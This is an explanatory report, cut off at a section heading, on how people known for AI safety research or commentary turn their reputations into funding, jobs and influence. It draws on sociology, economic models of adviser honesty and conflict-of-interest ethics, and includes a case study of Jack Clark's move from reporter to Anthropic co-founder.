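# How reputation in AI safety and AI commentary is converted into money, office and influence

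## Reputation, credibility and what it means to convert them

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. The field is tiny compared with the AI industry. Over the past decade, some people have become known for safety research, forecasting or commentary on AI, and have then used that reputation to raise money, found companies, enter government or steer philanthropy. Sceptics of AI risk, company executives and officials have made similar moves. Some of these moves put capable people where they are needed. Others give a decision to someone whose reputation comes from different work, or leave an audience relying on the judgment of someone who now has a financial stake. Telling these cases apart requires a few concepts, mostly from sociology, economics and philosophy.

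### The actors and the traffic between them

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Safety nonprofits study the risks from outside the labs. One of the oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent years studying how anyone could control a machine far more intelligent than people. Philanthropic funders, many of whom made their fortunes in technology, pay for much of this work. Some governments run their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models. Independent commentators write newsletters, make podcasts or publish forecasts.

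Universities also employ many researchers. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety and AI ethics and found about 71% of them in academia, with an average of 4.4 years' experience in the field. The team recruited mainly through one conference, so the academic share may be too high for the field as a whole. According to the paper, AI safety and AI ethics took shape as distinct fields only from the mid-2010s, which helps explain the short careers.

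People move easily between these organisations. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left it for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Six months later Fortune (2025) reported that he was joining a startup run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2021 only one of its publicly listed employees had not come from OpenAI, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. These moves are easy partly because a nonprofit that tests a model for dangerous behaviour wants many of the same skills as the company training that model. Social ties also help. Bo and colleagues cite critics who say that safety research grew up too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do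 the most good with limited resources, and that it shut out people who did not share the movement's assumptions. Whether or not those critics are right, people who share assumptions and acquaintances find it easy to vouch for one another.

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also major donors to AI safety research, so the same person could fund the lab's outside critics and own shares in the lab.

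### Three definitions

Reputation is what an audience believes about a person's ability and honesty, based on that person's past conduct. Credibility is how much weight the audience gives the person's next statement because of that reputation. Conversion means using a reputation earned in one role to gain money, position or influence in another.

Luís Cabral's *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (2005) uses "trust" for an expectation that someone will do something and "reputation" for a belief that someone is something. People ordinarily use "trust" for both. Repeated dealing supports trust, because a seller who would lose disappointed buyers has a reason to keep quality up. Reputation comes from evidence, which the audience uses to revise its beliefs. A person who changes roles can keep a reputation without still facing the threat that kept them careful. For example, subscribers can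 punish a newsletter writer by leaving, but they have much less influence over one whose income now comes from a company's shares.

Most job changes involve little conversion. A lab that hires an engineer for doing well on a hard coding test has checked the engineer's skill directly, and the engineer's public reputation hardly matters. Conversion begins when people rely on a reputation instead of checking for themselves. It also differs from fraud, because fraud requires deception and a person can convert an accurate reputation openly. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second funding round that Anthropic announced. A New York jury later convicted him of fraud for what he did with his customers' money, which would have been fraud even if he had never given money or interviews to anyone concerned about AI. Regulatory capture is a condition of an institution,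 in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Officials who leave for that industry may contribute to capture, but one departure does not establish it, and an agency can be captured without any departures, for example by depending on companies for all its information.

### Bourdieu on conversion

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave the best-known account of how standing can turn into money, and money into standing. *The Forms of Capital* (Bourdieu, 1986) defines capital as accumulated labour and describes three kinds. Economic capital converts directly into money. Cultural capital is knowledge and cultivation, which a person can carry in the head, own as books and instruments, or hold as a qualification. Social capital is what a person can draw on through a lasting network of people who recognise one another.

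Each form of capital can be converted into another, but this takes work and usually loses some of the value. People have to acquire knowledge themselves, which takes time. Connections help in an emergency only if someone has kept them up for years, apparently for their own sake. Bourdieu measures all of this in labour-time, which includes both the time stored in the capital and the time it takes to convert it. He thought the loss of value tends to grow the more the conversion is concealed. For example, a favour looks nobler than a loan because nobody records it as a debt, but that also makes it easier to forget.

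Qualifications make the exchange of knowledge for salary more reliable. A degree certifies knowledge regardless of who is judging it and lets employers compare holders, which helps determine how much that knowledge earns. AI safety has no equivalent licence or examination. A doctorate in machine learning certifies knowledge of the field, but not the ability to judge whether a future system will be dangerous, so people rely on reputation instead.

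Bourdieu also asked how an employer could acquire capital so bound up with a person "without buying the person", which would spoil the legitimacy that made the capital attractive. A lab that hires a respected critic faces this problem. It gains all of the critic's skill, but outsiders give less weight to the critic's approval once the critic is on the lab's payroll.

Bourdieu's theory includes claims this report doesn't need. He wanted to explain how well-off families pass on their advantages, and he argued that economic capital is ultimately at the root of the other kinds. One can use his account of the effort, delays and losses involved in conversion without accepting that claim. A bigger limitation is that he was not trying to separate deserved authority from undeserved. He used the term "symbolic capital" for cultural capital that people see as competence rather than as capital, and he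 treated this as a kind of misrecognition, although sometimes the competence is real.

### Merton and the second success

Reputation also grows by being used. The American sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have receive more. As Merton (1988), in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, restates it, eminent scientists receive outsized recognition for a given contribution while unknown ones receive little for comparable work. His first evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who described the bias as people who had gained from it, which makes them better witnesses than the aggrieved. (Merton later conceded that he had drawn on Zuckerman's material so heavily that the original paper should have carried both names.)

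One of his examples is a pair of papers that the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby wrote together in 1966. They published the papers back to back and alternated the order of their names. Readers cited the paper with Lewontin first some 525 times and the other about 310 times. The two men attributed the gap to Lewontin already being well known to population geneticists, the papers' main audience. But Hubby's paper described the method and Lewontin's gave the results, and results may attract more citations whoever is listed first.

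Merton's wider claim is that advantage accumulates: recognition brings resources, resources make further work possible, and that work brings more recognition. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), his original paper, connects this process with the concentration of funds and talent in a few places. He did not think the resulting gap widens for ever, because other forces eventually dampen the process. This suggests that the first move from research into money or office is the hard one. Afterwards the new position itself gives people a reason to listen, and it becomes difficult to tell how much of a person's standing still rests on the original work.

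### What carries over, and when it should

A person can bring four things into a new role: skill, inside information, trust and attention. Skill helps to the extent that the new tasks resemble the old ones. Inside information, learned through direct involvement, can be very valuable for a few months but then goes out of date, and the person may not have the right to use it. Trust is an audience's readiness to accept a statement without checking it. Because it depends on the audience, it can outlast the conduct that earned it. Attention means only that people are listening, so even a notorious person has plenty of it.

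A conversion is warranted to the extent that the new role needs what earned the reputation. Suppose a researcher has become known for finding flaws in AI models. If a government institute puts that researcher in charge of testing models, the fit is close. If investors give the same researcher a fund to manage, knowledge of AI is still useful, but the reputation is not evidence of skill at picking securities or controlling losses. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went from writing a widely read forecast to running an investment fund.) The degree of fit does not show a person's motives, and even a close fit does not remove a conflict of interest, in which equity or a career puts pressure on a judgement that others rely on.

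The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) named the poor fits in *Epistemic Trespassing*, which describes experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. Medical researchers tested his claims and found no such benefits, but makers of vitamin tablets still funded his campaign and made a lot of money from it. In the terms used here, Pauling brought trust and attention into medicine without the relevant skill.

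For Ballantyne, expertise in a field requires enough of its evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Many questions are what he calls hybridized, because answering them takes evidence or skills from more than one field. Experts who notice that they lack some of that evidence or skill have reason to be less confident, unless they have a defence. They might show that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that evidence from their own field already settles the question, or that their skills transfer. Ballantyne expects trespassers to use the last defence most often, and he is doubtful about it.

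Some psychological research supports him. In 1941 researchers in Cincinnati, repeating an experiment first performed in 1908, had schoolboys shoot BB guns at a target under water. When the experimenters changed the depth of the target, boys who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had only practised. So skill can transfer when the same principle holds in both settings. But the boys were still shooting into the same tank, with only the depth of water changed, and a legislature differs from a laboratory much more than that. Even a newcomer whose skill transferred perfectly would still lack the new field's evidence.

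The economics writer Noah Smith questioned the property metaphor in his Noahpinion reply, *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asking who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. The objection is a strong one for AI, since no discipline is the clear authority on what advanced systems will do to the world. Levy and Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. They think newcomers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that a justified trespasser also needs a good sense of when to defer, and to whom. This suggests checking, after a conversion as well as before it, whether an AI researcher who moves into government learns how it works or listens to people who know.

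### Why AI safety is prone to the problem

Whether a powerful model is safe to release is a hybridized question, one that draws on machine learning, computer security, economics, law and ethics. Bo and colleagues surveyed 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative specialists. They broadly agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people, but disagreed about which methods would produce valid evidence. The technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less. An outsider who wanted to rely on expert consensus would first have to decide which experts to count.

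Ballantyne and Dunning point out in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that non-experts often cannot recognise genuine expertise. A donor or legislator who cannot assess a technical argument will look at where its author has worked, who else takes the author seriously and who has already paid for the work. These are all facts about reputation, and the Matthew effect has influenced them.

The delay before advice can be checked makes this worse. Cabral models goods whose quality buyers learn only after paying, and even then imperfectly. Restaurant customers wait an evening. Someone who warns of a catastrophe within fifteen years is selling advice that the buyer may be unable to assess for fifteen years, and if nothing happens, the adviser can credit the precautions. Someone who dismisses the danger is equally hard to assess, because a quiet decade could also come shortly before a catastrophe.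 Plenty of work in the field can be checked quickly: code runs or fails, experiments replicate or don't, and forecasts with dates come due. But people earn reputations on that kind of work and then use their credibility to support claims that nobody can check yet, which is already a kind of conversion and can happen without anyone changing jobs.

### Jack Clark, from reporter to co-founder

Jack Clark is a useful case because his early moves are unusually well documented. He covered computing for the technology site The Register and then for Bloomberg, where he was, by his own description in a biography at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, the world's only neural network reporter. His editor, Alistair Barr, remembers that Clark's standard advice to anyone who wanted better AI stories was to read the research papers. Barr (2025), in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI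 in 2016*, also recounts how Clark came to know Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google. Clark tried to interview him at a conference in 2015 and later wrote a story about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper Amodei had worked on.

On 2 August 2016 Clark told his Bloomberg colleague Joe Weisenthal in a private message that he was leaving journalism for something connected to AI, which he thought more important than anything else. Weisenthal read the message out on the podcast episode *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (2026). Clark explained that he had been graphing AI progress in vision, sound and game playing, and had seen the start of exponential growth in all three.

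Much of the field now reads Clark's newsletter, *Import AI* (2016), but the dates make it very unlikely that the newsletter got him into OpenAI. The first issue, a page of links with dry comments, went out on 1 August. Three weeks later, in the fourth issue, he announced that he was joining OpenAI as Strategy and Communications Director. He said the job came down to explaining AI to journalists, researchers and regulators, and his skill as a reporter was almost exactly what it required. The job was also an unlikely way to make money. OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than a year old, and Barr told Clark that going there was a terrible idea.

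The mixture changed once Clark was inside OpenAI. By 2019 he was its policy director and spent perhaps half his time describing technical trends to policymakers and others. In an interview that year on episode 54 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, a show about careers that tackle pressing problems, he called himself a translator. He recommended that people interested in AI policy start newsletters, though he first acknowledged that he was biased because he wrote one. He said political staff kept telling him they needed things to read, and writing for them would let you "make friends with the very people you may want to work with". Bourdieu would have recognised this as building social capital, although Clark was much more open about it than Bourdieu's theory would predict.

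Clark left OpenAI around the end of 2020, in the same wave of departures as Amodei, and became one of Anthropic's seven co-founders. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million, it introduced the team through earlier research, including the language model GPT-3, work on scaling laws and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but listed no policy work or commentary. There is no record of how much Clark's public following mattered to his co-founders or their investors. His four years of policy work at OpenAI, which his colleagues had seen firsthand, would be enough to explain his place. On that reading, this conversion was also largely warranted, and it depended more on his colleagues' trust than on his skill at explaining papers.

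Advantage then accumulated, much as Merton would predict. Clark lists a seat on the US government's National AI Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024 and work with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He once put his weekly readership at 70,000. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a more recent biography from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, puts it above 100,000 and gives his title as Head of Public Benefit at Anthropic. In January 2025 Barr relayed a Forbes report that the co-founders were on course to become billionaires.

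Clark still writes *Import AI*, and its readers still benefit from the skill he built up as a reporter. But as a co-founder of Anthropic, he no longer has a reporter's independence from the companies he covers. He names his positions at Anthropic and OpenAI on the newsletter's "about" page. He thus discloses his interest while keeping it, and readers have to decide how far to discount what he writes about Anthropic, its competitors or the rules that would bind them.

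## When a trusted adviser stays honest and when cashing in pays

Since the 1980s, economists have studied when a trusted adviser gains more by staying honest than by telling a profitable lie and losing that trust. Their models are very simple and weren't made for AI commentary, but they show which facts about an adviser's situation affect that choice and which only seem to.

In these models, an adviser "cashes in" by misleading the people who trust them. Conversion is broader and can be entirely honest.

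### Friends, enemies and a five-term chairman

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser knows a fact that the listener needs and makes a statement about it. The listener acts on the statement, then learns the truth and can revise their opinion of the adviser before the next round. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk because lying carries no direct penalty, so only the adviser's record can make the statements believable.

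The adviser may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the listener to do the wrong thing. An enemy who lied from the start would soon have no listeners, so enemies begin by giving accurate and useful advice, as a friend would, and wait to lie until it will benefit them most. Sobel also concluded that a concern for reputation lets people maintain long relationships without binding contracts.

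*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a numerical example. A board chooses someone, say to chair a trade union club, for each of five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board every term. A more effective candidate is worth 1 if they follow the policy the board wants and 0 if they don't. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the effective candidate shares its aims. Otherwise the candidate is a radical hiding their views, who gets 2 from a term in office following the board's policy, 3 from a term in office following their own, and 1 from following their own out of office.

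If there were only one term, the board would pick the safe candidate, since a one in three chance of 1 is worth less than 0.5. With five terms, it can appoint the effective candidate and expect good behaviour for a while. In the third term, a disguised radical who breaks cover gets 3 now and 1 in each of the last two terms, out of office, for a total of 5. Playing along brings 2 now and an expected 4 later, for a total of 6. In the fourth term, both choices are worth 4, and the radical in effect tosses a coin. In the fifth term, there are no later payoffs to protect, so a radical still in office follows their own policy.

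After three terms of perfect conduct, the board still thinks there is a one in three chance that the candidate shares its aims, because a friend and a radical would both have behaved well. Only good conduct in the fourth term, when a radical might have defected, raises the figure to one in two. A long record is therefore weak evidence of an adviser's motives if the adviser never had much to gain by departing from it. The board nevertheless gets three good terms, even if the candidate was against it all along.

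People do sometimes behave this way in the laboratory. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* paired each receiver with the same sender for twenty periods, the fifth of which counted for more than the others. The sender was either benevolent and always truthful, or malevolent and opposed to the receiver's interests. One of the main findings was that some malevolent senders told the truth until the important period. The experimenters assigned these senders their hostile goals, so the result is evidence that people can find the tactic, but not of how many real advisers are looking for it.

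### What staying trusted is worth

In a simple model, an adviser gains by cashing in when the one-off gain exceeds the discounted value of staying trusted. The discount factor, *d*, is the value to the adviser today of one unit of income received a period from now. If trust brings in an income *w* in every later period, staying trusted is worth *dw* + *d*²*w* + *d*³*w* and so on, which adds up to *dw*/(1 − *d*).

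Suppose an adviser would gain 40 more today by lying than by being honest, but nobody would listen to them again, and being trusted is worth 10 in each later period. If the adviser's discount factor is 0.9, future trust is worth 90 today, so honesty is more profitable. At 0.5, it is worth only 10, so lying is more profitable. The two are equal at 0.8. Advisers with different discount factors could have the same reputation, income and scruples, and an audience that looked only at their past statements could not tell them apart.

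Impatience lowers an adviser's discount factor, and so should the chance of soon retiring, changing fields or losing the platform. A fixed end date also reduces the value of staying honest. At a discount factor of 0.9, five more periods of trust are worth about 37 and six are worth about 42, so our adviser needs to expect at least six more periods for honesty to be worth more than a gain of 40.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people give up money to protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up a joint venture in which a leader had private information about the returns and often gained more from investment than the followers did. Leaders protected their credibility by sometimes not recommending investment, even when the recommendation might have been profitable.

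A highly trusted adviser can be more likely to lie than a moderately trusted one. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) models a sender who makes announcements over a long period. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender (an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own), a sender with a middling reputation mixes truth and lies. One with a very high reputation lies whenever the truth is inconvenient, because its reputation can hardly rise further, and the audience still follows its advice. The paper mentions Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as possible examples but calls that evidence anecdotal.

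*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for experts who worry about seeming incompetent. People act more boldly on the advice of a highly regarded expert, which makes a failure more visible, so the expert demands better odds before recommending a risk. This result depends on failure being especially damaging to highly regarded experts, and the paper includes a counterexample in which the relation between reputation and caution can reverse. A high reputation alone is therefore a weak basis for predicting which way an adviser will lean.

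### Lies that look like bad luck

In Sobel's model, a false statement exposes the enemy as a liar once the truth comes out, but real advisers can say that their information was wrong. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque 1989, published in a journal in 1992) extends the model to advisers whose private information is noisy. The noise allows an opportunist to manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

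Klumpp later described how the manipulation would work in the same kind of market. An insider who learns that good news about a company is on the way first sells the shares short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The insider then claims to have bad news. If people believe it, the price drops, and the insider buys the shares back at a profit. The insider then buys more shares at the low price and profits again when the good news comes out.

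To see why an audience has trouble catching this person, suppose it initially puts the chance that an adviser is honest at 0.5. The adviser's private information is right 80% of the time. An honest adviser reports it faithfully and so makes correct calls 80% of the time. An opportunist who always reverses the information makes correct calls only 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the adviser is honest after one correct call:

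(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

A miss would sharply lower belief in the adviser's honesty, to 0.20. But an opportunist can lie more selectively. One who lies half the time will be right half the time, since some of the lies will happen to be true. A correct call then raises belief in the adviser's honesty to about 0.62, and a miss lowers it to about 0.29. The table also includes an opportunist who lies only one time in ten.

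| How often the opportunist lies | Belief in honesty after a correct call | Belief in honesty after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Half the time | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| One time in ten | 0.52 | 0.43 |

If advisers had perfect information, an honest one would never make a wrong call, so a single wrong call would reduce the audience's belief that the adviser is honest to zero in every row. That belief never reaches zero when information is noisy. If the audience thinks an opportunist would lie half the time, two correct calls after a wrong one are enough to bring belief back to about 0.5, where it started.

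The audience eventually learns. If this half-time liar makes ten calls and gets the expected five right, the audience's belief in their honesty falls to about 0.10. Ten calls take about two weeks for someone who predicts daily share prices, but could take a decade for someone who makes one big forecast a year. A careful opportunist would also lie less often as their reputation weakened.

Experimental evidence fits the distinction between lies that people can expose and lies that they can't. In the repeated game in *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020), investors could later detect some lies, while others remained deniable. When participants could build reputations, they told fewer detectable lies but no fewer deniable ones. This serious limit on what reputation can do helps explain why Benabou and Laroque concluded that markets may need restrictions on insiders' trading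 when nobody can easily verify what the insiders say.

### Believing the direction but not the confidence

The last two examples had one adviser with unusual influence. Klumpp (2006), in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*, asked what happens when many people have private information and can all trade and talk. The audience does better in that case, up to a point.

Suppose a trader has evidence that a share is worth more than its price. If many other informed traders report their evidence truthfully, the price after everyone has spoken will probably be close to the true value, whatever this trader says. The trader therefore does best to buy first and then tell the truth, since an optimistic statement nudges the price up. A trader with bad news sells and says so. Both are talking their book, meaning that they argue publicly for views that would make their own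 investments profitable. The audience can still believe them about whether the share is underpriced or overpriced, because they chose their investments based on their evidence.

But a buyer who is 60% sure would like the market to think it is 95% sure, because that would push the price up further. Listeners know this, so they have no reason to believe anyone's stated confidence. They can still do well without it. If 100 traders each have independent evidence that is right 60% of the time, more than half of them will have the right answer about 97% of the time. Klumpp proved more generally that as the number of informed traders grows, the public's estimate approaches what it would be if everyone had revealed everything, provided that people trading for unrelated reasons make up a small enough share of the market.

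The protection depends heavily on the commentators being independent. Commentators on AI often read the same papers, listen to the same podcasts and know the same people at the labs. If fifty of them repeat a single forecast, an audience has something closer to one opinion than fifty. A fairly safe inference from the model is that the protection also fails when a single person's statement can move opinion. If there is only one informed trader, no repeated dealings and no real chance that the trader is intrinsically honest, there is no reason to believe the trader's report.

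### Wanting to look clever

An adviser with no shares to sell can still have a reason to misreport. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model experts who care only about seeming well informed. An evaluator hears an expert's report and later compares it with what happened. They prove that, except in special cases, this comparison doesn't make the experts honest.

Their simplest example has two possible outcomes and an expert who doesn't know their own ability. Suppose the expert's evidence is right 80% of the time on average. The expert will report it truthfully only if people initially gave each outcome a chance between 20% and 80%. Suppose instead that everyone starts out 90% sure of a boom, and the expert finds evidence of a slump. Combining that evidence with the initial odds still leaves about a 69% chance of a boom. The expert predicts a boom because that is the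 better way to look competent, and the audience never hears about the contrary evidence. The expert hasn't been bribed or threatened, and sincerely thinks a boom is more likely.

In AI, the mechanism would work against whoever is in the minority in a particular group. Evidence of a slowdown might go unreported among people who expect rapid progress, and evidence of a sudden advance among sceptics. This is an inference that would need its own evidence, but it does mean that agreement among experts is less informative when they could all see the agreed answer in advance.

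Experts who know their own ability can err in the opposite direction. Abler experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs because they have better reason to trust their evidence. If the audience expects experts to state their overall beliefs, an expert who wants to seem able has an incentive to exaggerate. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, adding rivals does not change any of these incentives to distort, as long as the experts have independent evidence and value reputation in the standard way.

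*Professional Advice*, the companion paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen, reaches a result much like Klumpp's without any trading. The expert can credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength, and in equilibrium sends at most two different messages, however many words are available. This is a problem in a field where people often express their views as probabilities. If one commentator gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and another gives 40%, an audience that can't check either figure may learn little more than that both are worried. A long series of scored forecasts could show whether a person's 10% and 40% mean different things, but only for events that happen often enough to score.

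### Honest advisers who shade the truth

The advisers so far have wanted money or admiration. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) found that an adviser may lie too if they want exactly what the listener wants and care about reputation only because it will help their future advice be heard.

The listener suspects bias in a known direction. One of Morris's examples is an investor whose financial adviser may secretly be trying to unload a stock. A biased adviser recommends buying more often than an honest one, so any recommendation to buy makes the listener more suspicious. Suppose the listener initially puts the chance that the adviser is honest at 0.5, that the adviser's information is right 80% of the time, and that a biased adviser who sees bad signs recommends buying anyway half the time. Under Morris's formulas, the listener's estimate falls to 0.25 if the adviser recommends buying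 and turns out to be wrong. It still falls, to about 0.47, if the adviser recommends buying and turns out to be right. Recommending against the stock raises it to about 0.67, whatever happens to the price.

In Benabou and Laroque's model, being right always helps an adviser's reputation, because an opportunist wants to mislead and so is right less often than an honest adviser. In Morris's model, the biased adviser wants one particular decision, so the recommendation reveals the bias more than its accuracy does.

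An honest adviser who has good evidence for buying the stock must choose between helping the investor today and keeping the credibility to help later. If the later decisions matter enough, the adviser has an incentive to hide the evidence. The investor understands this and stops learning anything from a recommendation against the stock. In the extreme case, the adviser's statements carry no information, even though both people want the same thing. Morris found that advice becomes useless in this way only when today's decision matters little compared with future ones.

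He also did not conclude that listeners should ignore reputation. Watching for bias makes biased advisers behave better and helps the listener identify them, but the listener also loses some honest advice, and that loss can be larger or smaller than the gains. The result also depends on the adviser's evidence being a matter of judgement. If advisers could prove afterwards what they had known, concern for their reputation could keep them honest. It would also help if honest advisers disliked lying for its own sake, or could show their sincerity through a sacrifice that a biased person would be unwilling to make.

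Advisers on AI policy are often suspected of bias. Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab concludes, for good technical reasons, that a proposed safety rule would achieve nothing. Legislators may suspect the researcher of protecting the company, and on Morris's logic their suspicion may grow even if the researcher is right. A safety advocate who finds strong evidence of danger faces a similar problem when presenting it to people who think advocates always find danger. Either one might soften the message so that people will listen next time. The softened statement would then be a poor guide to what its author believes, and it would not be evidence of greed.

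Many audiences suspect bias in both directions. Morris noted that these opposite suspicions can cancel out when an adviser has only two possible messages, so the adviser can be honest without hurting their reputation. With more messages to choose from, advisers would tend to cluster in the middle. Experts who give moderate probabilities of disaster may be doing this, or they may believe those numbers. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, showed that unbiased experts will sometimes deliberately take an unpopular position for the sake of their reputations. Audiences therefore can't safely treat either a moderate or an unpopular position as a sign of sincerity.

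### How well this fits AI commentary

The models fit AI commentary best on the question of timing. The calculations so far assumed that the audience discovers a lie immediately. The patient adviser has a discount factor of 0.9 and a future worth 90. If the lie is a forecast that nobody can score for ten years, the adviser keeps earning 10 a year until then and loses only the later income, which is worth about 31 today. That is less than the 40 gained by lying, so the lie now pays. A delay of eight years is enough. This also assumes that the audience can be sure of a lie when the date arrives. The noise in any long-range forecast would make the eventual penalty even smaller.

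This applies equally to someone who exaggerates a distant danger to raise money for research and to someone who plays it down to protect a company's sales, though it doesn't show that anybody has done either. It suggests that an adviser's concern for reputation is weak assurance that a claim about the distant future is honest, and that shorter-term forecasts on related questions are worth having.

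A person who sincerely expects AI to upend society within two years has less reason than most people to protect a reputation whose benefits would come over decades. At a discount factor of 0.9, two more years of trust at 10 a year are worth only about 17, so a gain of 40 from cashing in looks attractive. A sceptic who expects an ordinary thirty-year career has more reason to protect a reputation, although the sceptic's central claim, that nothing dramatic will happen for a long time, also takes longer to test.

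Still, a short horizon is only a reason to look more closely at what a person stands to gain. Money may also be worth less after the upheaval, which reduces the gain from cashing in. And if the important decisions get made in the next two years, a person who cares about them will badly want people to listen. If trust were worth 30 a year during that period instead of 10, two years of it would be worth about 51, and honesty would again be the better choice. The prediction of upheaval will also soon be tested, so someone who didn't believe it and planned a long career would be taking a considerable risk by making it.

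The models describe motives less well. Most of them divide advisers into honest people who never lie and opportunists who lie whenever they benefit from it. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) uses this division, but it also cites experiments in which many people prefer to be honest and some keep their word to live up to others' expectations. Real advisers can want to prevent a disaster, enjoy being famous and hope their shares go up, all at once. They may be scrupulous about facts but careless about emphasis. They also speak to several audiences, so a commentator who loses researchers' trust may gain a larger following elsewhere. Exposure then does the commentator much less harm than it does in these models.

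Sincere error is harder still to tell apart from dishonesty. The opportunist who had good information and lied half the time was right 50% of the time, but so would an honest person with no useful information be. The calculation that identified the opportunist worked only because the audience already knew how accurate an honest adviser should be, and nobody knows that for forecasts of advanced AI. A string of failed predictions is a good reason to stop relying on someone's predictions, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty by itself.

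Telling an honest adviser from an opportunist would take evidence of what the person believed at the time. Private messages or trades might provide it. The manipulator in Klumpp's example bought shares soon after announcing bad news about them, and a record of that would be damning. Someone whose investments match their public statements has a conflict of interest but probably means what they say. However, people can talk themselves into a belief that happens to be profitable. Checking for hypocrisy would not catch them, because they believe their own advice and invest accordingly. These models also leave them out, since the opportunist in each one knows the truth and chooses to hide it.

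## What counts as a conflict of interest

Under the rules of professions such as medicine and law, a person has a conflict of interest if their situation makes poor judgement likely, even if no one has shown that they lied or deceived themselves.

### A fact about a situation

In an influential definition by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, a conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe creates a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. Thompson wrote for doctors in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009) restated the idea and added a guide to judging how severe a conflict is.

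The primary interest is whatever the work is for, such as a patient's health, an accurate test of an AI model or the best use of a donor's money. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are respectable and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

A researcher who owns shares in a frontier lab has a conflict of interest when testing the lab's new model for dangerous abilities. This is true even if the researcher never thinks about the shares and correctly reports that the model has no such abilities, because the term describes the conditions under which someone makes a judgement, not the quality of the judgement.

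Bias is an actual lean in someone's judgement, and people with nothing at stake can have it. When a secondary interest actually overrides the primary one, Thompson calls that a different kind of offence, which may amount to negligence, misconduct or bribery. Disagreement requires neither bias nor a conflict of interest, since two researchers with no money involved can read the same evidence and differ about how dangerous AI is. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which uses a close variant of Thompson's definition, also excludes conflicts of obligation, in which two duties collide. For example, a researcher who finds a way to make a model assist cyberattacks may have a duty to warn the public and a duty to potential victims to stay silent, and neither duty is secondary.

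People accused of a conflict often reply that money would never sway them, and point to their reputation. Thompson answers that finding out what motivated someone would require an intrusive investigation, which would usually fail because decisions have several causes and people do not fully know their own motives. Others ask critics to judge the decision and ignore the finances, but most people affected by the decision cannot judge it, and those who can may do so too late to prevent the damage.

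A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not refute the claim. Google once dismissed critical research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, had funded it. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) noted the irony that Google was accepting the principle they wanted to apply to its own grants. Oracle's funding was a good reason for readers to look harder at the research, but they could not tell from it whether the findings were true.

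Conflicts also come in degrees. Under Thompson's guide, severity depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm could follow. The likelihood depends on the size of the secondary interest relative to normal income in the profession, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how far the effects would spread, and whether independent people review the decision. A lab technician following a fixed procedure has a milder conflict than the scientist who designed the study, even if both own the same shares.

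### The interests people have in AI

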